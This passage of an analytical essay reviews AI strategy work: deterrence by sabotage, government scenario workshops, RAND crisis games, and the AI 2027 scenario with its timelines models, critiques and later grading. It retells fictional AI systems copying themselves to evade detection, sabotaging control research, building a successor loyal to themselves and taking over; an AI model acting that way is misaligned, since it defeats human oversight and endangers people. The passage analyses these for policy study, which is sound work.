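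Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their claim that states will attack a project they fear. It also supports MIRI's position, because the United States was bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, some fifteen years after Stuxnet, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

It is also doubtful that the threat would make a rival stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month as the plan, objected that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid attack. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state which expected such a response would race at all costs. Even if one did, they argue, it would have to spend heavily on protection,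 would have a reason to avoid the most threatening methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These effects would be useful but much more modest than preventing a superintelligence.

A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hurry. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the race rewards a government for launching an unfinished and unsafe AGI to stop its rival from launching one first. Threats against that government's data centres would leave it even less time to finish the safety work.

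### What if the prize is smaller?

All of this assumes that falling behind would be a disaster. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned, contains conflicting views on that and much else. In it, political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, because nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. He worries more about small groups getting weapons of mass destruction.

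Suppose he is right and domination is out of reach, so that the harm from losing the race is 30 instead of 100. With the other figures unchanged, the expected harm is 18 from waiting and 9 + 20 = 29 from sabotage, so there is no reason to attack. But Karl Mueller, a co-author of the RAND commentary, points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects a disarming strike may still start a war to prevent it. This gives scenario writers an uncomfortable influence, since a convincing story about decisive advantage can lead a government to expect such a strike.

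Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how fast AI should be developed. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments can only guess what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage expects AI to handle most economically valuable computer work by 2027 and thinks haste is already making companies careless. Kreps's argument depends heavily on the race being open, but competitors who fear theft or sabotage have strong reasons to hide their work.

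Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can help, because military and civilian AI often look identical and inspectors would have to see a state's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets.

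Others at RAND have looked for ways to make losing the race less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict, by making the AI industry harder to disable. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by contrast, recommends that AI projects stay vulnerable.

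### Scenarios for officials

The British Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 before the Bletchley summit of 2023, after consulting experts inside and outside government. The scenarios vary in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well states cooperate. In one scenario, AI disappoints investors. In another, a company launches a system it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The other three deal with unpredictable AI agents that anyone can obtain, mass job losses, and widespread scams and other misuse. The office presented the scenarios as plausible futures for officials to test policies against, not as predictions.

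The Centre for Future Generations gave each of its five scenarios two endings. It sorted the scenarios by whether AI research by AI speeds up progress or progress levels off, and by whether one developer dominates or many compete. In "Plateau", models stop improving much and a leading company bets on one enormous training run. If the run fails, investors pull out, but cheap open models spread and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open model, somebody removes its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack shops and town councils. By comparing the endings, an official can see that the results of encouraging open models depend on whether the training run succeeds.

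The think tank also concludes that futures without much disruption are unlikely. The scenarios cannot support this forecast because they were chosen partly for their relevance to policymakers. Part of the "Plateau" scenario, in which progress levels off by late 2026, is already out of date.

Officials took part directly in a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. They read a background paper beforehand and spent a day on five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI stalls near its current level. In the next, AI stops short of AGI but people depend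 on it too much. The other three involve superintelligence. People can control several superintelligent systems in one scenario and a single system in another, while in the last there are one or more that nobody can control. The British scenarios from 2023 went no further than AGI.

The main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Participants also suggested arms control, safeguards against a single executive or political leader seizing control of AI, and a ban on developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The organisers had picked scenarios to bring out neglected dangers, so it is unsurprising that the group found some. The suggestions are more informative because they cover abuse by a country's own leaders, which RAND's five problems do not.

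### RAND's games

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises resemble a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who are chosen for their careers and knowledge and need no preparation. In most versions, they play cabinet-level officials and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players receive news of a crisis, discuss what to recommend to the president, and then receive more news that changes the problem.

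*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Players learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government help. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it bypassed normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players with the same intelligence reports reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that their ideas about AGI influenced them more than the facts of the crisis.

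In the exercise "Robot Insurgency", a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and about a week later in game time investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of the exercise in another *Infinite Potential* report. Players wanted very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought the government might be almost unable to stop the agents once they had spread widely. Players asked for faster ways to analyse AI systems, backup communications and infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines.

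By October 2025 RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the programme. That comes to about 13 players per two-hour game. A third *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, including senior officials. RAND now says it has run hundreds of games in total.

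Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue for such preparation without relying on an AGI forecast. They recall that officials could see the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes and had to improvise. A contingency plan can be worth writing even for an unlikely crisis, because it takes few resources. The same reasoning would not justify an expensive or dangerous policy, such as preparing to bomb data centres.

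### Whether the exercises changed anything

RAND designed the games to find out what officials would need to know and have in a crisis, and its note-takers recorded what players said, so the games are a poor way to learn whether playing changed anyone's mind. Players in "Two Moonshots" may have arrived with their views on AGI or formed them during the discussion. Even a change of mind would not prove that a player had learned something true. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that working through a detailed crisis can make it seem more likely than it is, and "Robot Insurgency" requires players to assume that rogue AI agents exist.

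War games have sometimes affected policy. In the Pentagon's 1983 game Proud Prophet, a limited nuclear exchange grew into a war that would have killed hundreds of millions of people. The strategist Paul Bracken later argued that the game led senior officials to drop several ideas about fighting a limited nuclear war. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took part, and they had the authority to change the plans they had just seen fail. Players in RAND's AI games include senior officials, but no one has yet publicly credited an AI game with a comparable effect.

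There is also little record of *Superintelligence Strategy* reaching government. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's center, based its submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on the paper, so officials at least received its ideas. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite MAIM next to a recommendation that states consider rules for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation". A government office helped run the workshop that led to their report, but CIGI published it in 2026 as its authors' own opinion, so it is not quite an official citation of the plan.

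RAND could test the effect of its games fairly cheaply. It could ask officials for their estimates and preferred policies before a game and again some months later. For comparison, it could ask the same questions of a similar group who had only read a briefing on the crisis.

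## AI 2027: how it was made, who read it and how it has held up

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 online on 3 April 2025, a month after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. Anyone could read it, whereas RAND's crisis games reached officials about a dozen at a time. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it automates its own research and builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of the two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. The US vice president said seven weeks after publication that he had read it.

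### How the team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had posted a similar scenario in August 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years of AI. He predicted that models would reason in written steps, that developers would get better answers by using more computing power on each one, that the US government would impose sweeping controls on chip exports, and that a single training run would cost $100 million. *AI 2027* notes that he wrote this more than a year before ChatGPT was released, but acknowledges that he also got many things wrong (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025).

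OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, which limited what he could say in public, and the sequel he had promised did not appear. He broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His record is encouraging, but it rests largely on one forecast. He has an audience partly because that forecast turned out well, while people who made bad forecasts in 2021 are mostly overlooked.

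Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. He describes the work in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety. Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher, joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a lot to the scenario's success.

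The team wrote the first few months, asked what would happen next, and kept going until they reached an ending. They threw out the draft and started again many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical research.

Five supplements explain the forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff (the speed of progress after AI takes over coding), the AI's goals and security. The team finished most of the work on computing power early and used the numbers directly in the story. For the goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. But they wrote the supplements on timelines and takeoff late, when changing the story's dates would have required extensive rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that these two mainly explained the team's reasoning.

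The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgement in early 2024, not from the timelines model. He thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers mainly had to train it for those. An error in the model still weakens the published case for 2027.

### From coding agents to Agent-4

In the story, the AI agents of 2025 are clumsy personal assistants but useful programmers. OpenBrain concentrates on models that can help with AI research, and by early 2026 its Agent-1 makes algorithms improve 50% faster. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026 its leader begins to nationalise AI research and orders a giant data centre at a nuclear power plant.

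In the scenario, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model might be able to break into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection, and the company decides not to release it. In February, OpenBrain shows it to the National Security Council and the Pentagon. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the president's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it.

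Chinese spies then steal Agent-2. The president orders cyberattacks on China's main AI project, but they do little damage because China has cut much of the project off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The theft shapes much of the later plot because it keeps China only a few months behind, so anyone who proposes slowing down has to explain why China would not catch up.

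In March, Agent-3 becomes a better programmer than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because experiments need scarce computers and each extra programmer adds less than the last. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research as a whole, and 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. That is roughly a fiftyfold speedup, which, by the earlier bottleneck arithmetic, is possible only if the work that AI cannot speed up takes no more than 2% of research time today.

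Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Only a small part rewards honesty, and outside a narrow range of subjects the trainers cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 ends up valuing success and progress in AI, and treats the company's rules roughly as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. It has no reason to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design its successor, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

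American officials have meanwhile drawn up plans to bomb Chinese data centres and to seize those of OpenBrain's competitors under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. A much smaller group plans for a rogue AI, which most officials think unlikely. China would like an arms control treaty, but American diplomats do not take up its approaches.

### The vote and the two endings

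OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research into how to control AI. The company wants to continue, so an employee resigns and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether a committee of government officials and company leaders votes to slow down.

In the "race" ending, they continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own goals, and the government and the company come to depend on the new system for nearly everything. In 2028 robots start building factories that make more robots, in special zones where the American and Chinese AIs can do as they like. The two governments sign a treaty that hands power to a joint AI, unaware that neither of their own systems is loyal to them. By 2030 the AI no longer needs people, and it kills almost all of them with a biological weapon.

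In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain pauses for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI. Its next systems do what people want, although nobody has had time to confirm this. China's AI is still misaligned, and China again strikes a deal with the United States.

People survive in this ending, but the small committee that took the vote is left in charge of an obedient superintelligence. Lifland concedes in the AXRP interview that this may be a large concentration of power. In their story, the team solved the problem of losing control of AI but not the problem of who controls the committee, which they had not set out to solve. An official who treated this ending as the goal would be aiming for something very close to the outcome feared by people who warn about AI being used to seize power.

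The team thought the race ending more likely. They added the second ending to show that a better outcome was possible and to avoid seeming more confident of disaster than they were, not as a model to follow. They tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on a pause of two or three months being long enough, but every version required governments to behave in ways the team found unrealistic. In a note to the scenario, the AI Futures Project denies trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hopes that none of the events described happen.

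Lifland also puts the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone at less than 50%, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thinks keeping people alive would require very little from such a system. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would have the particular goals the story assigns to it. The authors were therefore much less confident in the most memorable part of AI 2027 than in the general direction of events.

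### The most likely year and the median

The title led many readers to think that the team expected superhuman AI in 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year (the mode), but their median, the date by which they thought the chance had reached 50%, was later.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% over the following decades. The most likely single year is 2027, but the forecaster still puts a 75% chance on AGI arriving later. The median is 2029, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%.

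Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the team started writing and had moved to 2028 by the time they published. In November 2025 the team added a note about this to the website. Two months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) to correct news articles about their revised forecasts. Some journalists had attributed Lifland's dates, which are later, to Kokotajlo because the project's website displayed Lifland's by default.

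The difference matters less to a government than the headlines suggested, because the cheap contingency plans that Chorev and Predd recommend would be worth writing whether the median forecast was 2029 or 2035.

### How the timelines model works

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two methods to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is cheap enough that 5% of the company's computing budget can run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers.

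The first extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, timed by how long a skilled person needs for them. In March 2025 the horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes, and Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated that it doubled every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of working time, or 250 hours. That is 1,000 times as long as 15 minutes, so it takes about ten doublings:

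10 × 4.5 = 45 months, or the end of 2028

Both forecasters also thought that growth might be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. Ten doublings then take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 29 months, or August 2027

Lifland set the required horizon much higher, at ten years, which takes a little over 16 doublings to reach. Those doublings take about 73 months at a constant pace but 37 if they speed up. The model then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, subtracts one because companies have better models than the public does, and shortens the whole period because AI helps with the research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

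The second method, which they preferred, starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would roughly match the best people on it, and then how long it would take to close the gaps between the test and real work at an AI company. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, supplied its own estimates. The table gives the median estimate for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

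| Gap between the test and real work | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
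| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* endorses the method, so the disagreement comes from the forecasters' inputs, most of which are educated guesses. After allowing for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, the three medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033.

### What the critics found

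The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection is that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever its starting value. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date was still the middle of 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

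Lifland and Jurkovic had also treated the 10% as certain. METR's data had only 11 points, and titotal fitted two different curves to them about equally well. One curve reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. Slightly different but defensible choices about which points to trust could lead titotal to forecast a superhuman coder within a year, in ten years or never.

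The second method had problems too. Lifland and Jurkovic had published a curve showing when AI would master RE-Bench, but the simulation instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. The curve depended on the assumption that AI would eventually score a third higher than the best human. Running the model backwards implied that AI research was going 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic estimated the speedup from AI at 3% to 30%. A graph that the team had shared widely as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model.

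*Comments on AI 2027* raises the more general objection that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so researchers discover new gaps whenever AI closes the known ones. The reply there was that earlier tests had been much more obviously remote from the real work, although people had admittedly once thought an AI would need general intelligence to win at chess.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledged several errors, and the project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. A bug in the code had caused the error in the backward run. In one example, the program had AI multiplying the pace of progress by 3.06 halfway to the superhuman coder, when the correct figure was 1.87. Fixing this alone moved the median back nine months. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's result for the first method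 from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The team stood by the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. The team argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length therefore has an infinite horizon, which it can reach in a finite time only if the horizon grows faster than exponentially. They also argued that going from a 1,000-year task to a 2,000-year task requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. titotal had doubted both points, partly because developers have far more examples of short tasks to train on than of long ones.

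The argument about infinity is sound if AI surpasses people at tasks of every length. But it does not show that the speed-up had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right figure, and the forecast depends heavily on both. The team's broader defence was that people have to make decisions that depend on AGI timelines, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is reasonable as long as readers know how much of the result is intuition. In December 2025, eight months after many readers first saw graphs that suggested a firmer basis, the team added a disclaimer saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

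### How the predictions have held up

The scenario gives dates and numbers, so people can check its predictions. The AI Futures Project first did so in February 2026. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though other ways of averaging gave results from 58% to 84%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected it to come somewhat later still, because growth in computing power and research staff was likely to slow.

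AI 2027 correctly predicted that the agents of 2025 would impress people in demonstrations, often fail in practice, and do best at coding. It predicted revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion. Computing power grew mostly on schedule.

The main misses were these:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, was 74.5% in mid-2025. The team had predicted 85%.
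- The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The top American companies were within two months of each other, whereas OpenBrain has a lead of three to nine months.
- AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because the team had overestimated how much it was helping at the start.

The close race between American companies matters to the plot because, if several of them automate research at about the same time, a president cannot slow AI development by dealing with only one.

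In August 2026 the project regraded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This is higher than the earlier figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the team had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow.

The AI 2027 team thought their chapter on coding in early 2026 was very accurate and their chapter on China, set a few months later, was more of a miss. Chinese models were a few months behind, as the scenario had predicted. But as far as the team could tell, Beijing had not merged its AI companies' research or made computing power for AI an overriding priority. This is the most serious error so far for anyone using the scenario to make security policy, since the theft and the arms race in the scenario follow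 from these changes in Chinese policy. The team's largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

None of this tests the second half of the story. The misaligned AI researchers, the vote and the takeover all come after the point where the team says its uncertainty increases sharply. Even if the scenario is right about revenue and coding, it could be wrong about what a superintelligence would want.

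After *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo pushed back his median forecast for AGI from 2028 to about 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland brought his date forward by a similar amount, though he has consistently expected later dates than Kokotajlo.

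By August the team no longer relied mainly on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needs. They gave most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. Growing the part above 1 from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028.

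This method is less sensitive to its inputs than the old one. Estimates of present uplift range from at most 1.2, which METR found but thought was too low, to 4, which Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. With the other figures unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date in 2029 and 4 gives late 2027. In Kokotajlo's case, the team's other two methods gave results close to those of the first. Brendan Halstead, the project's third forecaster, put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%. All these forecasts assume that no government slows the technology down.

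Lifland wrote in August that his original median forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the model's. The record so far suggests that the team predicted the direction of events well but that its dates were somewhat early.

### Who read it

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, according to a post by the team, quoted by titotal. The team gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, and a YouTube video about the scenario drew millions of views. Yoshua Bengio recommended it, while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. Lifland said the response was larger than he had expected, but he was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, for which the team had offered prizes.

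Vance's remarks are the best evidence that AI 2027 reached the top of government. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, a New York Times podcast interview from May 2025, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on the programme. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, partly because of the arms race. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves enslaved to AI under Chinese control. He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, but that Pope Leo could.

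Vance's interview is clear evidence of the first of the four grades of influence, since it shows that an official had read AI 2027. It partly meets the second, because he referred to the scenario in public, though only in conversation and not in a speech or official document. The third is doubtful, because "arms race" is one of the scenario's terms but officials had talked about AI in this way for years. There is no sign of the fourth, since nothing he said in the interview amounts to a change from the position he had taken in Paris that February.

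There is also little evidence that the scenario influenced Congress. A member of the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026, so senators at least wanted to hear from the group. But that was nearly 18 months after publication, and the group's later work could have prompted the invitation. Lifland, when asked on AXRP about the scenario's reception, talked about readers, critics and newcomers to AI safety, and did not mention a bill or a government decision.

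### Two readings of Vance's answer

Some readers were delighted with the interview because a vice president had taken a question about runaway AI seriously and had not ruled out a pause. In their view, AI 2027 had brought the risk of losing control of AI to the attention of one of the few people who could act on it.

Others thought the scenario had failed, because *AI 2027* depicts the race as the reason people lose control, while Vance saw the race as a reason not to stop. The White House in the scenario acts on the same objection, with fatal results. In a radio interview reported in Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, Vance told Glenn Beck that keeping the American lead over China in AI would be critical.

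The second reading fits his words better. Douthat raised the idea of a pause, so Vance's answer shows only that he was willing to discuss it. The scenario also allows his interpretation, since a reader who doubts that an AI would turn on its makers can take it as a warning about Chinese spies and weak security, and conclude that OpenBrain needed better protection and a longer lead. But there is no record of what Vance thought about a pause before he read the scenario. He might have dismissed the question outright, in which case "I don't know" was a real change.

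AI 2027 also did little to address his objection. In both endings the United States and China reach a deal only after they have built superintelligence, so the story never shows how either country could check that the other had stopped before then. The team addressed that problem in its next scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, which recommends a verified slowdown by both countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

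## Promises of abundance, the case for ordinary change, and the charge of hype, 2025

About ten weeks after AI 2027 appeared, Sam Altman presented AI that speeds up AI research as good news. In *The Gentle Singularity*, posted on his blog on 10 June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that people were close to building superintelligence. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that produce new insights, and 2027 might bring robots that work in the real world. In the 2030s, he wrote, people would still love their families and swim in lakes, but intelligence and energy would become so plentiful that, with good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

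Two Princeton computer scientists argued in April that even very capable AI would take decades to change the economy. Social scientists asked what AI companies gained from promising abundance.

### The developers' promises

Altman had argued in February 2025 that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so every tenfold increase in spending buys a gain of the same size. Investors can keep paying for these gains only if each is worth about ten times as much as the one before. Altman claimed that the value of intelligence rises even faster, but offered no measurements.

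He asked little of government. He planned first to ensure that AI reliably does what people collectively want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. Society would set broad limits on its use. He proposed no law or agency, and did not say who would decide that the first step was complete. In September he said he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. He hoped to build much of this infrastructure in the United States, which would be hard without the government's help on power and permits.

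Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has promised even more. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the security scholar Jon Lindsay (2025) quotes him as foreseeing "an era of radical abundance" in which AGI cures terrible diseases, finds new sources of energy and helps people colonise the galaxy. Hassabis did not ask governments for anything in that forecast, although he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

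Mark Zuckerberg wants everyone to have their own superintelligence. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence* reported that when he announced this goal in July 2025, he contrasted it with the rest of the industry's focus on automating work. He developed the idea in an August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He sees too much control by one entity as the biggest risk, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if such skills were widespread, people would use them to find and repair weak points.

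The analogy suits a courtroom, where both sides get a turn and a judge decides, but it is weaker where attacking is easier than defending. Zuckerberg admits that there is little precedent for judging the danger from biological weapons, and he wants defenders always to have more resources than attackers.

He also asks more of government than Altman does. AI companies would give it partly trained versions of new models to use and review, and lend it engineers to protect critical infrastructure. Officials would be very wary of restricting what individuals can use. Early government access conflicts with his aim of favouring individuals over institutions, because the government would have the most powerful models before its citizens did. Access would also be unequal among citizens, since Meta would offer a free version and auction extra computing power.

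### Why ordinary change would be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a very different future in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which came out two weeks after AI 2027 by coincidence. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but took decades to do it. They divide the process into four stages:

1. Invention: researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
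2. Innovation: companies turn the methods into products.
3. Adoption: a person or firm decides to use a product.
4. Diffusion: use spreads through society as firms reorganise and laws and habits change.

Even when a technology is invented quickly, its adoption can be slow. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from just replacing their old power source with electricity. The gains came when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

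Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against counting users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is what one would get if AI made those hours 25% more productive:

3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

Even if AI had doubled what people got done in those hours, the gain would have been at most 3.5%.

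Adoption is slowest where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, because complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses. Regulators slow adoption further. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each trial only as far as safety allowed.

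Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more capable, but they think people can prevent it from gaining too much power. Companies can audit and monitor a system, build in automatic shut-offs, and give it access only to what its task requires. They expect an AI that misreads its instructions to fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with major ones. An AI that hides its aims might do the minor jobs well. They call such deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect it.

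"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats catastrophic misalignment as speculative, in the sense that the true risk might be zero. They worry more about inequality, mass surveillance, concentrated power and support for authoritarian rule, which come from people using AI for their own ends. But they do not analyse military AI, so a defence ministry can base only part of its policy on their work.

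### Resilience or restriction

Non-proliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because the know-how is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would make society more fragile, because if most products depended on a few permitted models, attackers could exploit the same flaw in many products, and a single leak could undo the policy.

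"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter can catch a phishing attempt whoever wrote it. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders.

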